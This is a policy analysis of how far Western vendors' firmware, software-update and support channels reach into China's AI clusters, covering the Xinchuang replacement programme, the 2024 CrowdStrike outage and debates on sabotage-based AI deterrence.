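# How far Western updates and vendor support reach into China's AI computing

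## What an update channel is and what it can do to an AI cluster

An AI cluster is a group of computers, often thousands, that work together to train or run artificial intelligence models. Most of the calculation happens on accelerators, which are chips built for AI work, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Huawei's Ascend line. Makers keep fixing faults, closing security holes and adding functions for years after they sell these products. An update channel is the path by which new software reaches a product already in use. There is usually also a support channel, which includes the maker's engineers, spare parts, licences and remote diagnosis.

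These channels give a vendor some practical ability to affect a product after the sale. That ability is the vendor's reach, and a government with authority over the vendor may be able to use it for its own ends.

Much of the equipment in China's AI data centers came from firms in the United States or allied countries. The Chinese government is replacing foreign information technology with domestic products through a programme called Xinchuang, and Chinese AI developers are moving work to Ascend chips. Each replacement removes a foreign vendor's update channel, but other foreign channels usually remain in the same machine. American data centers also contain Chinese-made components that run their own software. How much reach each side still has depends on practical details of how updates are delivered.

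### From the vendor's build system to the machine

Suppose a network card in a training cluster drops its connection under heavy load, and the maker writes a fix that changes the card's firmware. The US standards agency NIST describes firmware as software that gives low-level control of a device's hardware and stays in its memory when the power goes off.

The maker's engineers edit the source code, and a build system turns it into a package that the card can run. Testing comes next. Joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2024), the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA advises manufacturers to put every change to code or configuration through well-defined phases to catch new faults before they reach customers. The American edition, CISA's *Safe Software Deployment*, sets out six.

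Then the maker signs the package. A program reduces the package to a short fingerprint and combines it with the signing key, a secret that only the maker holds. The card carries a matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot produce them. If anyone alters even one byte after signing, the fingerprint no longer matches and the card rejects the package. So a valid signature is good evidence that the software came from the maker and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show that the software is harmless, because a vendor that meant to do damage, or that acted under government orders, would sign the damaging version with the same key.

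Some vendors push their updates, which means the product stays connected to the vendor's servers and installs what they send, at a time the vendor chooses. Security software often works this way because information about new threats goes out of date quickly. Other updates stay on a server until the customer's engineers download them, which is the usual arrangement for firmware and drivers in large data centers. Some operators keep their machines off the internet entirely. They download updates on another computer and copy them to an offline mirror, a local store from which the cluster takes its updates. With a mirror, updates reach the machines later, and only after a person has handled them.

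Careful customers test updates themselves. Meta (2024) reports updating more than 50 different components in its AI training clusters. It takes a small number of servers out of production, applies every pending upgrade, puts them back and moves on to the next batch. It introduces new upgrades in phases, its software drops upgrades that fail, and the process halts if too many machines are out of action. Meta does this for reliability, since one slow server can hold up a job that runs across thousands. The same routine would limit the damage from a harmful update whose effects showed early, but it would do less against one that behaved normally during the trial. Meta also tries to stay current with firmware, to get new features and lower failure rates, so it willingly accepts its vendors' updates.

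The last step is installation. A firmware update needs authentication from the device's maker and authorization from its owner, according to the trade publication TechTarget. Many servers check the firmware again whenever they start. According to Electronic Design's *Secure Tomorrow's Data Centers with Platform Firmware Resiliency*, the hardware verifies the signature on the first piece of firmware, and each later piece must pass a check before it runs, up to the operating system. These checks matter because firmware runs beneath the programs that might inspect it. Regenscheid's *BIOS Protection Guidelines for Servers* calls unauthorized changes to the BIOS, the firmware that starts a computer, a significant threat because of its "unique and privileged position". Regenscheid's later *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (2018) adds ways to detect such changes and recover from them. Both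 documents concern unauthorized changes, but the machine would treat a bad update as authorized if the maker had signed it and the owner had approved it.

### The layers that receive updates

A server contains devices from several makers, and each maker may have its own keys and update channel. A cluster adds switches, power equipment and a lot of software.

| Layer | What an update changes | Examples of suppliers |
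|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | Firmware, drivers, and the software between AI programs and the chip (Nvidia's CUDA, Huawei's CANN) | Nvidia, AMD, Huawei |
| Host processors | Start-up firmware and corrections to how the processor carries out instructions | Intel, AMD, Hygon |
| Operating system | The core program that shares out the machine's resources, and its drivers | Red Hat, Canonical, Kylin |
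| Security and virtualization software | Threat detection rules; the software that divides one machine into several | CrowdStrike, VMware, Sangfor |
| AI frameworks | Code for building and training models | PyTorch (open source), Huawei's MindSpore |
| Network equipment | Firmware in switches, network cards and optical transceivers, the modules that turn electrical signals into light | Nvidia, Huawei, Innolight |
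| Power equipment | Firmware in backup power supplies, batteries and inverters | Schneider Electric, Vertiv, Sungrow |

These layers are updated at very different rates. NIST notes that a device's owner may rarely or never update its firmware, so the channel for some components is hardly used. Meta updates its AI hardware far more often. Its engineers can quickly restart the software inside a training job, but drivers and firmware often take hours to install or need a reboot, so they roll those out gradually. Vendors high in the stack therefore get more frequent chances to change something than vendors low in the stack, but changes lower down are harder to see and can survive a complete reinstallation of everything above them.

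### Alteration, disablement and withdrawal

A vendor, or a government that pressures it, could use these channels against a customer in three ways. The vendor could deliver a harmful change (alteration), switch a product off remotely (disablement), or end updates and support (withdrawal), after which the product degrades or stays unpatched.

Alteration asks the most of the vendor. Four conditions have to hold together:

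1. The product is still in use.
2. The update gets to it.
3. The machine accepts the update as genuine.
4. No one catches the change first.

An update can alter the cluster only if all four conditions hold, so the probability of alteration is no higher than that of the least likely condition. An operator can protect the cluster by preventing any one of them. Refusing delivery is generally the easiest, but it leaves old faults unfixed.

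A vendor does not need secrecy to disable a product. If the product already has an off switch and a live connection, the vendor sends a command that the machine accepts as genuine. The customer's engineers have no new software to test, and they will notice the result at once anyway. Some licensed products check in periodically and stop when they receive no valid answer, so the vendor doesn't have to send anything. But a product without a built-in switch would first need an update that added one, and all four conditions would then apply again.

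Withdrawing updates and support works only if the product is still in use and still depends on its maker. The maker does not have to deliver, sign or conceal anything, and an offline mirror is no defence because it stops receiving new updates. Withdrawal is slow to take effect, since the existing driver keeps working. Problems build up as parts fail, as new AI models need software that the old driver cannot run, and as outsiders find security holes that nobody will fix.

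What an update channel can do depends heavily on the details of the cluster, as two invented examples show. The first cluster belongs to a Chinese company with 8,000 Nvidia accelerators and has no link to the internet. Every few months, the company's engineers download Nvidia's latest drivers and firmware, test them on a handful of servers for two weeks and copy them to an offline mirror. The chips are in use and accept Nvidia's signature, so two conditions are met. Delivery is up to the customer, who can skip a release or stay for years on a version that works. Escaping notice would be even harder. The trial might expose the change, and if the same release went to customers around the world, any of them might find it first. A special version for this one customer would avoid that risk, but the company could detect it by comparing its copy with someone else's. Without a connection, Nvidia's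 optional fleet-monitoring software could not report back and disablement would fail, but withdrawal would still work in full.

In the second cluster the company has bought Ascend chips, and Huawei updates both their firmware and CANN. The chips accept updates signed by Huawei, and no American vendor makes updates for them or holds the signing key. American vendors therefore have no reach at this layer, whether for alteration, disablement or withdrawal. A foreign agency could still try to break into Huawei or the cluster, but that would be ordinary espionage, without a supplier's advantages. Huawei's own reach is close to complete, and the government best placed to pressure Huawei is China's. The accelerator is only one row of the table, however. The same servers might contain an American network card or run a framework with code from an open-source project abroad, and each of those would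 have to be checked against the same conditions.

### Why strategists care about sabotage

Interest in the vulnerability of AI clusters grew with a proposal about deterrence, *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025). They assume that a state in sole possession of superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could dominate every other state. They argue that rivals who saw this coming would sabotage the leading project, and that the expectation of sabotage would discourage anyone from making the attempt. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. The threats escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattack, then to physical attack on data centers and wider hostilities.

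A vendor's channel is only one possible instrument of such a policy, but writers on the subject do consider suppliers. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) lists supply-chain vulnerabilities among the non-physical threats to AI data centers. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years, which is closer to withdrawal than to alteration.

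In *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025), David Abecassis argues that a credible threat of sabotage requires both capability and will, and he doubts the capability. Developers track a training run closely and can return to an earlier saved state if someone corrupts it. Destroying hardware by cyberattack is also uncertain. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have. AI hardware is spread over many sites and operators, some of whom would switch off the power in time, so sabotage would delay a project but not stop it. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis cites, American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both sides continued more slowly. He concedes that this is weak evidence, but there is little other evidence. A vendor's update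 channel would partly solve the problem of reaching enough machines, since an update is meant for every machine of its type, but installing updates in batches, as Meta does, removes much of that advantage.

Doubts that a state would be willing to attack are mainly about retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, which might make China hesitate to attack an American project. Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, writes that the basic threat "just isn't credible", because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. An attack would also be hard to time. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025),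 Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips and data centers are poor measures of how close a rival is to superintelligence, so a state might attack a harmless cloud-computing project or miss the dangerous one.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that deterrence can be useful without being airtight. A rival who expects sabotage must divert money from research to protection, and may avoid the riskiest methods. They also think present-day AI development is easy to disrupt because its data centers are huge and its security is lax. This seems a fair answer to critics who demand the near-certainty of nuclear retaliation, but it doesn't settle what attackers are capable of. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung still found it unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's AI programme.

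A sabotage threat that works once may not work again. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, ask whether sabotage methods might run out as each side uses them up and strengthens its defences. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that a deterrence regime would probably be temporary anyway, because hardware and algorithms keep improving. The problem looks worse for vendor channels than for most methods. A customer who discovers a harmful update will stop installing that vendor's releases, and so may the vendor's customers in friendly countries. The vendor would lose sales and its government would lose the channel. Altering updates is therefore a poor basis for a standing threat, even if it might work once. Withdrawing updates or support works better as a repeated threat because it does not depend on deception, although each use gives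 customers another reason to buy elsewhere.

American clusters are exposed to sabotage too. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls the lack of a clear strategy for deterring theft and sabotage of American AI systems a significant gap. Some analysts at RAND, the American policy research organization, would put more weight on surviving an attack. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the AI ecosystem more resilient, and Mazarr suggests dispersing its parts, hardening them and adding spare capacity.

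## Xinchuang: replacing foreign operating systems and processors

China's main way of reducing its exposure is to stop buying foreign products. The Xinchuang programme, whose name means roughly "IT innovation", covers computers, processors, operating systems, databases and business software. It began by replacing hardware from IBM, Cisco and Dell, then moved on to software. *China Intensifies Push to 'Delete America' From Its Technology* (Lin, 2024), a Wall Street Journal report, links the drive partly to the former National Security Agency contractor Edward Snowden, whose 2013 disclosures of American hacking in China strengthened Xi Jinping's resolve. US export controls have since given the programme a second justification, because a government that can order a vendor to stop selling can usually order it to stop providing support.

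Under Xinchuang, government offices follow purchasing standards, and state-owned companies follow orders from the agency that supervises them. Both consult official lists of approved products. No single law sets out the policy. Most of China's well-known AI developers are private companies, so Xinchuang's effect on AI computing depends heavily on how far these duties extend to them.

### Who has to buy Chinese

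The finance and industry ministries issued the main purchasing standards in December 2023, but these are sometimes called the 2024 guidelines because the Financial Times reported on them the following March. The server notice from China's Ministry of Finance (2023) requires Party and government bodies from the township level up, and the public institutions that support them, to specify processors and operating systems that have passed a state "safe and reliable" evaluation. Other buyers may leave the requirement out. A public university buying a GPU server could therefore still ask for an Intel processor, and government procurement rules do not apply to private companies' purchases.

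Enforcement relies heavily on trust. A supplier meets the standard when bidding by signing a written promise, and the buyer may not test the server or demand a test report until delivery. Offices could also still buy computers with foreign processors or Microsoft Windows if they registered and explained the purchase, according to the trade publication Verdict's summary of the Financial Times report.

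### The lists of approved products

The China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center and a state center that specializes in protecting official secrets lead the evaluation. The first list appeared on 26 December 2023. It covered processors, operating systems and centralized databases, and Fortune (2024) reported that it contained no foreign processor makers. The evaluators look at a product's core technology, security safeguards and long-term sustainability, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2026). Sustainability bears directly on withdrawal because it concerns whether the developer can keep making and maintaining the product.

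In May 2024 the evaluators added a higher grade, Level II. The brokerage Chasing Securities (2024) counted ten processors at that level and four at Level I, along with three desktop and seven server operating systems. Some of the operating systems came from internet cloud companies, which suggests private firms see value in approval even when no one requires them to buy approved products.

AI chips joined the scheme in May 2026. DIGITIMES's *China clears 9 domestic AI chips for state procurement* (2026) names nine that passed, all at Level I, including Huawei's Ascend 310 and 910. Cambricon, one of China's leading AI chip designers, was missing, according to Li's *China Debuts First AI Chip Security List, Naming Huawei and Alibaba* (2026). But Cambricon is on a separate procurement list for ministries, state companies and public institutions, according to Tom's Hardware's *China starts list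 of government-approved AI hardware suppliers*. A chip evidently doesn't have to pass the security evaluation to be acceptable to state buyers, so neither list alone covers everything they may buy.

Approvals last three years. Those from the first round therefore run out in late December 2026 unless the two centers renew them.

### Document 79 and the 2027 deadline

State-owned companies answer to the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), which issued Document 79 in September 2022. Sources give two very different accounts of what it contains.

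Lin, citing people familiar with the order, writes that it requires state-owned companies in finance, energy and other sectors to replace the foreign software in their IT systems by 2027 and to report their progress every quarter. The order was so sensitive that SASAC let senior officials and executives see it but not copy it.

The other account comes from the text that SASAC posted on its website in April 2023. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, published an English translation, *Notice on the Initiative to Launch Value Creation Benchmarking Against World-Class Enterprises* (2024). This version is a management circular about profits, costs and corporate governance. It tells state firms to invest in technologies that affect national security and to help build "safe and reliable" supply chains, but its target year is 2025 and it does not mention removing foreign software. CSET's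 editors point out the difference between the two accounts.

Both accounts could be accurate. Officials may have seen a fuller text than the public one, or received separate instructions under the same number. The secrecy Lin describes would explain why the accounts differ, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the wording, exceptions or penalties. State firms have been buying more domestic products, which fits the reported order, though commercial caution about US sanctions would also lead them to do this. It seems fair to treat 2027 as a deadline that a newspaper reported from unnamed sources and that many state firms appear to be working towards.

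Even by the Journal's account, the order leaves out a lot. The quarterly reports cover replacements for foreign software used in email, human resources and business management. An operating system on an AI server would presumably count as foreign software in an IT system, but a processor would not, and the order was probably not meant to cover network card firmware.

### Operating systems

Nearly all AI servers run Linux, an open-source system that many companies package and support, so Windows has little to do with AI computing, though it gets most of the attention in coverage of Xinchuang. The Western Linux companies that matter here are Red Hat and Canonical. Chinese users have already lost updates from Red Hat once, when it ended CentOS for commercial reasons. Many Chinese companies ran this free system on their servers, and the last updates came in June 2024. The machines kept working,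 but their owners had to find another source of security fixes.

The Chinese Ministry of Finance's *操作系统政府采购需求标准（2023年版）* (2023) sets update and support requirements for operating systems bought by the government. The servers that hold a supplier's code and patches must be located in China. Administrators must be able to install updates offline and reverse them, or at least be warned if an update can't be reversed. The supplier must provide source code that an outside body can inspect and that engineers can rebuild into the working product. Server systems must come with at least 13 years of maintenance, including the final years when they receive only security fixes.

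The clauses on source code review and reversible updates make alterations to the software harder to hide and easier to undo, while those on domestic patch servers and long maintenance periods protect against the withdrawal of support. However, the standard permits open-source code, and the main domestic systems all build on Linux, which programmers around the world write.

Huawei started openEuler, which competes most directly with Red Hat's products, and later gave it to a Chinese open-source foundation. Community teams responsible for releases, quality and automated builds approve each update before release. In a notice from August 2026, openEuler (2026) listed updates for five supported versions in a single week. The oldest version received fixes for 58 known vulnerabilities and two other faults, and the next round was due about a week later. For an operator who had relied on Red Hat for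 regular security fixes, openEuler would be a working replacement.

Kylin and UnionTech's UOS run on desktops and servers in government offices and state firms. A state-owned company co-leads the effort behind UOS, and Kylin comes from a company with military links. The early versions were poor. A local official told Lin that opening and closing a spreadsheet on Kylin took a whole day in 2016. The official compared the latest version to Windows 7, which dates from 2009.

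Linux distributors normally sign the packages they publish, and the distributors of Kylin and UOS are Chinese. The purchasing standard also requires the system to support Chinese encryption algorithms, include the root certificate of China's national certification authority, and warn users about unsigned packages. Microsoft and Red Hat cannot issue an update that a Kylin or UOS machine would accept as coming from its maker.

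A domestic operating system can still deliver a foreign company's updates. An openEuler security bulletin from 2026 lists a vulnerability in microcode_ctl, a package that delivers corrections for x86 processors, the type Intel and AMD make. The bulletin also lists a repair for Hygon's Chinese-made chips. On a server with an Intel processor, such a correction comes from Intel, which encrypts and signs it. The openEuler maintainers can decline to distribute the file, but they cannot read or edit its contents. Replacing Red Hat with openEuler on that server therefore removes Red Hat's reach but does not change Intel's.

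### Processors

The May 2024 list includes six Chinese processor families, all with some foreign ancestry. Tom's Hardware's *China's telco companies are gradually shifting to Chinese CPUs* traces most of these origins.

| Processor family | Level in May 2024 | Foreign origin of the design |
|---|---|---|
| Kunpeng (Huawei) | II | Arm instruction set, from the UK and US |
| Phytium | II | Arm instruction set |
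| Hygon C86 | II, with one model at I | AMD's Zen design |
| Loongson | II, with one model at I | Largely MIPS, an American instruction set; Loongson claims LoongArch as its own |
| Zhaoxin | I | x86, through a subsidiary of Taiwan's Via Technologies |
| Sunway | I | Alpha, an American design from the 1990s |

The evaluators seem to care more about whether the Chinese company can now secure and maintain a chip than about who invented it. Hygon's C86-4G, which is based on a recent American design, reached Level II, while Sunway's chip, whose design Chinese engineers have developed on their own for many years, reached only Level I.

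An instruction set is the set of commands that a processor understands, and a licence to use one gives the licensor no connection to finished chips. Huawei's Kunpeng processors use Arm's instruction set, but Huawei maintains them itself. Huawei's *Test Result List* records that Kunpeng servers passed tests for upgrading their secure operating system through Huawei's own management controller and for blocking a return to an older version. Arm, or a government with authority over it, could deny Huawei newer designs, which would slow down the next generation of Kunpeng without affecting any server already in use.

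Hygon is a harder case, because it started from a complete AMD design. Tom's Hardware also reports that GlobalFoundries made parts of its processors in the United States. AMD's engineers know the original design well and might know of weaknesses that Hygon has missed. But to alter a Hygon processor through an update, AMD would need a signing key that the chip accepts. Whether it has ever held one depends on how the two companies arranged the original transfer. AMD said in 2019 that it would not license newer designs to its Chinese partners, but Hygon kept developing the line without AMD's help and got its C86-4G approved in 2024.

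Loongson has gone furthest in presenting its work as independent. Its 3C6000 server processor has 16 cores and runs at 2.2 GHz. *Loongson 3C6000 Server CPU* (2025), from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology, gives its peak speed as 844.8 billion high-precision calculations a second. The developers call the chip competitive with mainstream foreign server processors, but it is made with a 12-nanometer process that is several generations old, which probably limits how well it compares on speed and power use.

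LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, ranked first on the TOP500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers in June 2026. Shenzhen Government Online (2026) says it contains no separate accelerators and runs on entirely domestic hardware and software. This suggests that domestic processors and software are good enough to run a very large machine. On a second test, which uses the lower-precision arithmetic common in AI, TOP500 placed LineShine fourth, at 7.92 exaflops, against 16.7 for the leader. AI developers still want accelerators, and in systems that use them, the host processor mostly prepares data and coordinates the work.

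### Start-up firmware

The Chinese authorities have given start-up firmware much less attention. Server makers have traditionally obtained it from American Megatrends and Phoenix in the United States or Insyde in Taiwan. China has its own suppliers, including Byosoft, but the official rules do not require anyone to use them.

The Chinese Ministry of Finance's *通用服务器政府采购需求标准（2023版）* (2023), a government procurement standard for general-purpose servers, covers two kinds of firmware. The BIOS starts the machine. The other kind runs the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the motherboard that lets staff manage a server remotely even when the main processor is off. The standard specifies a BMC that can switch the server on and off over a network, reinstall its operating system and update both kinds of firmware. It lists these functions at length but does not specify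 who should write the code. A hardware device that checks firmware before it starts is optional.

MLex's description of the "safe and reliable" evaluation lists processors, AI chips, operating systems, databases and printer control chips, but does not mention boot firmware. A government office could apparently buy a server with a Loongson processor, the Kylin operating system and American boot firmware, and still comply with the rules.

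A firmware supplier usually sells its code to a server maker, which adapts the code to its own motherboards, tests the result and signs it. This limits the risk that American suppliers pose to servers from Chinese brands. The supplier has no direct access to the machines, so a harmful change would have to get through the Chinese company's build and testing before it could reach a customer. Withdrawal would do more harm, since the server maker might struggle to fix the supplier's code without help. Huawei avoids even that problem in its Kunpeng servers, where it provides the processor and the management controller itself.

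A Chinese company that supplies firmware for servers with Intel processors has to combine its own code with some start-up components from Intel. Intel provides these as finished files with its own signature, and the company has to include them unchanged.

### The accusations against Intel

In October 2024 the Cybersecurity Association of China, an industry body supervised by the country's internet regulator, called for an official review of Intel's products. It complained that Intel's chips had too many security holes and that recent desktop processors crashed too often. It also criticized remote-management technology that Intel had helped design. Most seriously, it alleged that the Management Engine, a small processor with its own firmware built into Intel's chips, was a backdoor serving American intelligence. Intel replied that it took security and quality seriously and would stay in contact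 with the authorities.

The association's evidence varied widely in quality. Researchers had already published the security holes, and Intel had acknowledged both the holes and the crashes. It addressed the crashes partly with microcode updates, a normal use of an update channel. The association also cited a hidden setting that turns off most of the Management Engine. Outside researchers had found the setting in 2017 and linked it to a National Security Agency programme for protecting sensitive computers. The setting is good evidence that the agency did not want the component running on its own machines, but weak evidence that the agency could use it to get into other people's. The association gave no example of a harmful update from Intel.

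The association's underlying worry was still reasonable. The Management Engine runs beneath the operating system, Intel signs its firmware, and owners can do little to check what it does. That gives Intel a technical capability that could be abused, whether or not anyone has done so. The complaint about remote management is weaker because it would apply to Chinese servers too. The finance ministry's server standard specifies IPMI 2.0 or a comparable interface, and IPMI is the technology the association criticized.

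### How far replacement has gone

The best figures come from state-owned telecommunications companies, which buy servers in large numbers. Around 2024, Tom's Hardware, citing the state-controlled Global Times, reported that China Telecom planned to buy 156,000 servers, 67.5% of them with Chinese processors. Four years earlier, the domestic share was 19.9% and Intel's was 79.4%. At China Mobile, the domestic share rose from about 21% in 2020 to 43.5%.

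These are shares of new purchases, and the mix of servers in use changes more slowly. If China Telecom had bought the same number of servers in each of the five years and the domestic share had risen steadily from 19.9% to 67.5%, only about 44% of the servers bought over the period would be domestic. Large companies often keep servers for five years or more, so many Intel machines would still be running when Chinese processors dominated the tenders. Even in the latest tender, state-owned China Telecom allotted about 50,000 servers, nearly a third of the order, to foreign processors.

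In a 2018 tender, the customs office in Ningbo asked for Dell or Hewlett Packard Enterprise servers with Intel processors. Five years later it asked for Chinese servers with Huawei chips. China's share of Hewlett Packard Enterprise's revenue fell from 14.1% in 2018 to 4% in 2023. Chinese vendors took more than half of the country's database market for the first time in 2022. People familiar with state companies' purchasing told Lin, who collected these figures, that some of the companies were slow to switch because they worried about the stability of domestic products in essential business systems.

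There are no comparable figures for private AI companies, but the wider market gives some indication. In late 2025 Intel and AMD still held most of the market for server and desktop processors, in China as elsewhere. A Morgan Stanley survey of 135 chief information officers in China found private companies more willing than before to buy domestic software, and many respondents expected their own firms to use Windows less. Even so, these firms could keep using a lot of foreign equipment for years.

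### Does the 2027 deadline close the channel?

A government office that follows the purchasing standards will end up with a Chinese processor and operating system, leaving the foreign vendors of the old products almost nothing to update there. The standards are enough to bring this about without Document 79. Some older machines will remain, as will purchases that officials have registered as exceptions, and start-up firmware may still contain American code.

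The effect on state-owned companies is less certain. The telecommunications companies run large data centers, including some for AI, and the reported order would put pressure on them to replace Red Hat or Windows by 2027. It would not clearly require them to remove the Intel processors they already have. If they replace servers only when they wear out, some bought in 2024 will still be in use at the end of the decade.

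The mandate largely excludes private AI companies. Neither the purchasing standards nor Document 79, as the Journal describes it, requires private developers to remove Intel processors from training clusters. These companies may have little foreign exposure through their operating systems anyway, because several of China's big cloud companies maintain their own versions of Linux. The cloud companies adopted those versions mainly for cost and control, and would probably keep them even if Xinchuang ended.

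The choice of host processor tends to follow the choice of accelerator. Most Nvidia servers come with Intel or AMD processors, while Huawei generally pairs its Ascend chips with its own Kunpeng processors. A private company will therefore keep its American host processors for as long as it runs its Nvidia clusters, whatever happens in 2027. If it switches to Ascend, it will usually replace its American accelerators and host processors together.

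Intel and AMD could do fairly little with the remaining channel. Neither company can ordinarily push an update into a Chinese data center, since the operator has to take it from a server maker or an operating-system distributor first. Disablement is unlikely because a host processor does not need to contact its maker to keep working. Alteration is possible in principle, because the processor would accept an update signed by its maker and the customer could not read the contents. But Intel distributes the same microcode to customers worldwide, so a harmful version would also put American and allied data centers at risk. Withdrawal is the easiest option. Chinese operators' processors would still run normally, but only Intel or AMD could properly fix newly discovered security holes.

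Beijing has other measures for cases that Xinchuang doesn't cover, including a 2025 order on foreign AI chips in state-funded data centers and a 2026 notice on American and Israeli security software. For private AI companies, how quickly foreign reach declines will likely depend more on these measures and the supply of Ascend chips than on the 2027 deadline.

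## Security software and the 2024 CrowdStrike outage

The American and Israeli security software covered by the 2026 notice gives its makers more reach than almost anything else in a data center. A security vendor may send new instructions to a customer's machines every day, while a processor maker can go months without changing anything in them. In July 2024 one security vendor, the Texas company CrowdStrike, accidentally crashed millions of computers by sending out faulty instructions. The outage gave an unusually clear view of what a security vendor's update channel can do, and of how little that channel extended into China.

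### Privileges, updates and data

Security programs look for signs of an intruder, such as a process that starts unexpectedly. To see such events on Windows, many of them install a driver in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains that a kernel driver can watch the whole system and load early enough to catch malicious programs that start before ordinary software does. It also resists tampering, even by an attacker with administrator privileges. But a failure in the kernel usually stops the whole machine, while an ordinary program can fail and restart.

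CrowdStrike updates its program, the Falcon sensor, in two ways. New sensor versions contain new code and go through long internal testing and Microsoft's certification. Between versions, the company sends what it calls Rapid Response Content, which tells the existing code what behaviour to look for. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes this content as configuration data that lets the sensor keep up with new threats without code changes. Microsoft certifies each sensor version together with the content current at that time, so later content reaches the kernel driver without being certified again. Microsoft is also speeding up updates to its own security product. In May 2026 it began releasing some Defender updates separately from the monthly Windows updates, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft changes how Defender for Endpoint EDR updates are delivered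 on Windows* (2026).

The sensor also records activity on the machine and sends the records to CrowdStrike, which uses them to improve its detection. An AI developer's records could reveal which programs run on which machines, even if no files left the building.

The US government described the danger in June 2024, when it banned the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky from the American market. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers* (2024) lists the company's broad access to customers' information and its ability to install malicious software (alteration) and selectively deny updates (withdrawal). The announcement cites no harmful update from Kaspersky, so the case rested on what the company could do and on the Russian government's power over it.

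### The faulty update of July 2024

In February 2024 CrowdStrike gave its Windows sensor a new way to detect attacks that abuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. The definition for the new detection rules listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. This caused no problems at first because the early rules all accepted any value in the 21st field, so the sensor never had to read it. On 19 July the company sent out two more rules, one of which required a particular value in that field. When the sensor tried to read the missing value, it read memory past the end of its list and crashed Windows.

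CrowdStrike's checking program had approved the rules because it, too, expected 21 inputs. The company had not released them in stages, which would have let it stop after the first failures. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. The affected users included airlines, banks and hospitals. Many computers crashed again each time they restarted, and Microsoft published instructions for repairing them by hand. By 29 July about 99% of the Windows sensors were back online.

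The outage is strong evidence that a vendor can get an update onto customers' machines without their checking it. The file was genuine, the machines accepted it, and most customers had no chance to try it on a few computers first. The outage is weaker evidence that a vendor could alter those machines unnoticed, because the fault was obvious at once and everyone soon knew where it came from. The bug would also have been little use for making hidden changes. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) reports that an outside review agreed attackers could not exploit it.

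CrowdStrike now releases new rules to successively larger groups of machines and lets customers choose where and when to install them. In June 2025, Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced a private trial of tools that let security products run outside the kernel. These changes should limit the damage from another accident. Staged release does little to stop a deliberately harmful update because the vendor controls the stages, so customers' new ability to delay updates is more useful in that case.

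### Who was hit in China

The outage reached China on a Friday afternoon and mostly hit foreign companies. In *Microsoft outage leaves China largely untouched as tech self-sufficiency campaign pays off*, Chen, Feng and Pan quote an employee at a foreign company in Shanghai who said almost everyone in the office was affected. Guests at some Sheraton, Marriott and Hyatt hotels had trouble checking in. Beijing's and Shanghai's international airports ran normally. None of the press accounts gives the number of machines that failed in China.

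Windows had about 87% of personal computer shipments in mainland China in 2023, according to figures from the research firm Canalys in NBC Chicago's *Here's why China was largely unaffected by Friday's IT outage* (2024). But local companies "basically do not use CrowdStrike products", said Gao Feng, a research director at the consultancy Gartner, in the same report. CrowdStrike did not sell its software on the mainland, according to Chen, Lv and Liu (2024), in *Chinese Cybersecurity Stocks Soar After Global IT Outage*. Foreign firms presumably brought it to China by installing the same security software in their offices there as everywhere else.

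Some Chinese commentators took the outage as proof that technological independence works, including experts cited in Shao (2024), *Global tech outage raises security alert*, a report in the state-run China Daily. They are partly right, since Chinese companies typically buy security software from domestic firms such as Tencent and 360, and the core system behind the country's airline bookings does not run on Windows. But the BBC's *How China swerved worst of global tech meltdown* points out that few Chinese organizations would buy from CrowdStrike anyway, because it is an American firm that had been vocal about Chinese hacking. The BBC also quotes a security expert who attributes China's limited disruption to Microsoft's practice of running its Chinese cloud services through a local partner, 21Vianet. That seems a weaker explanation, because the fault lay in CrowdStrike's software on individual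 machines. Independence from American vendors also does not prevent this kind of accident, since a Chinese security company that updates its customers' machines the way CrowdStrike does could crash them too.

### What it means for AI clusters

CrowdStrike sent the faulty content only to certain Windows machines, so the outage isn't direct evidence of whether a foreign vendor could stop a Chinese training run on Linux servers. But Microsoft notes that kernel code has the same weakness on every operating system, so a bad security driver could bring down a Linux server too.

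The risk depends largely on whether operators install security software on the servers that do the training, which Chinese AI developers rarely disclose. Operators have good reasons to leave it off, since it uses processor time and a crash on one server can interrupt the whole job. Foreign security products are more likely to be on engineers' laptops or in the firewalls that filter the cluster's network traffic. A failure there could lock staff out for a day while the training job continued. Even if the training servers crashed, the developer would usually lose only the hours of work since the model was last saved.

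### The January 2026 notice

In January 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had told companies to stop using security software from more than a dozen American and Israeli firms. Firstpost's *China tells tech firms to ditch US, Israeli cyber software* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, cites three people briefed on the matter who said officials feared the software could collect confidential information and send it abroad. Reuters could not establish how many companies had received the notice.

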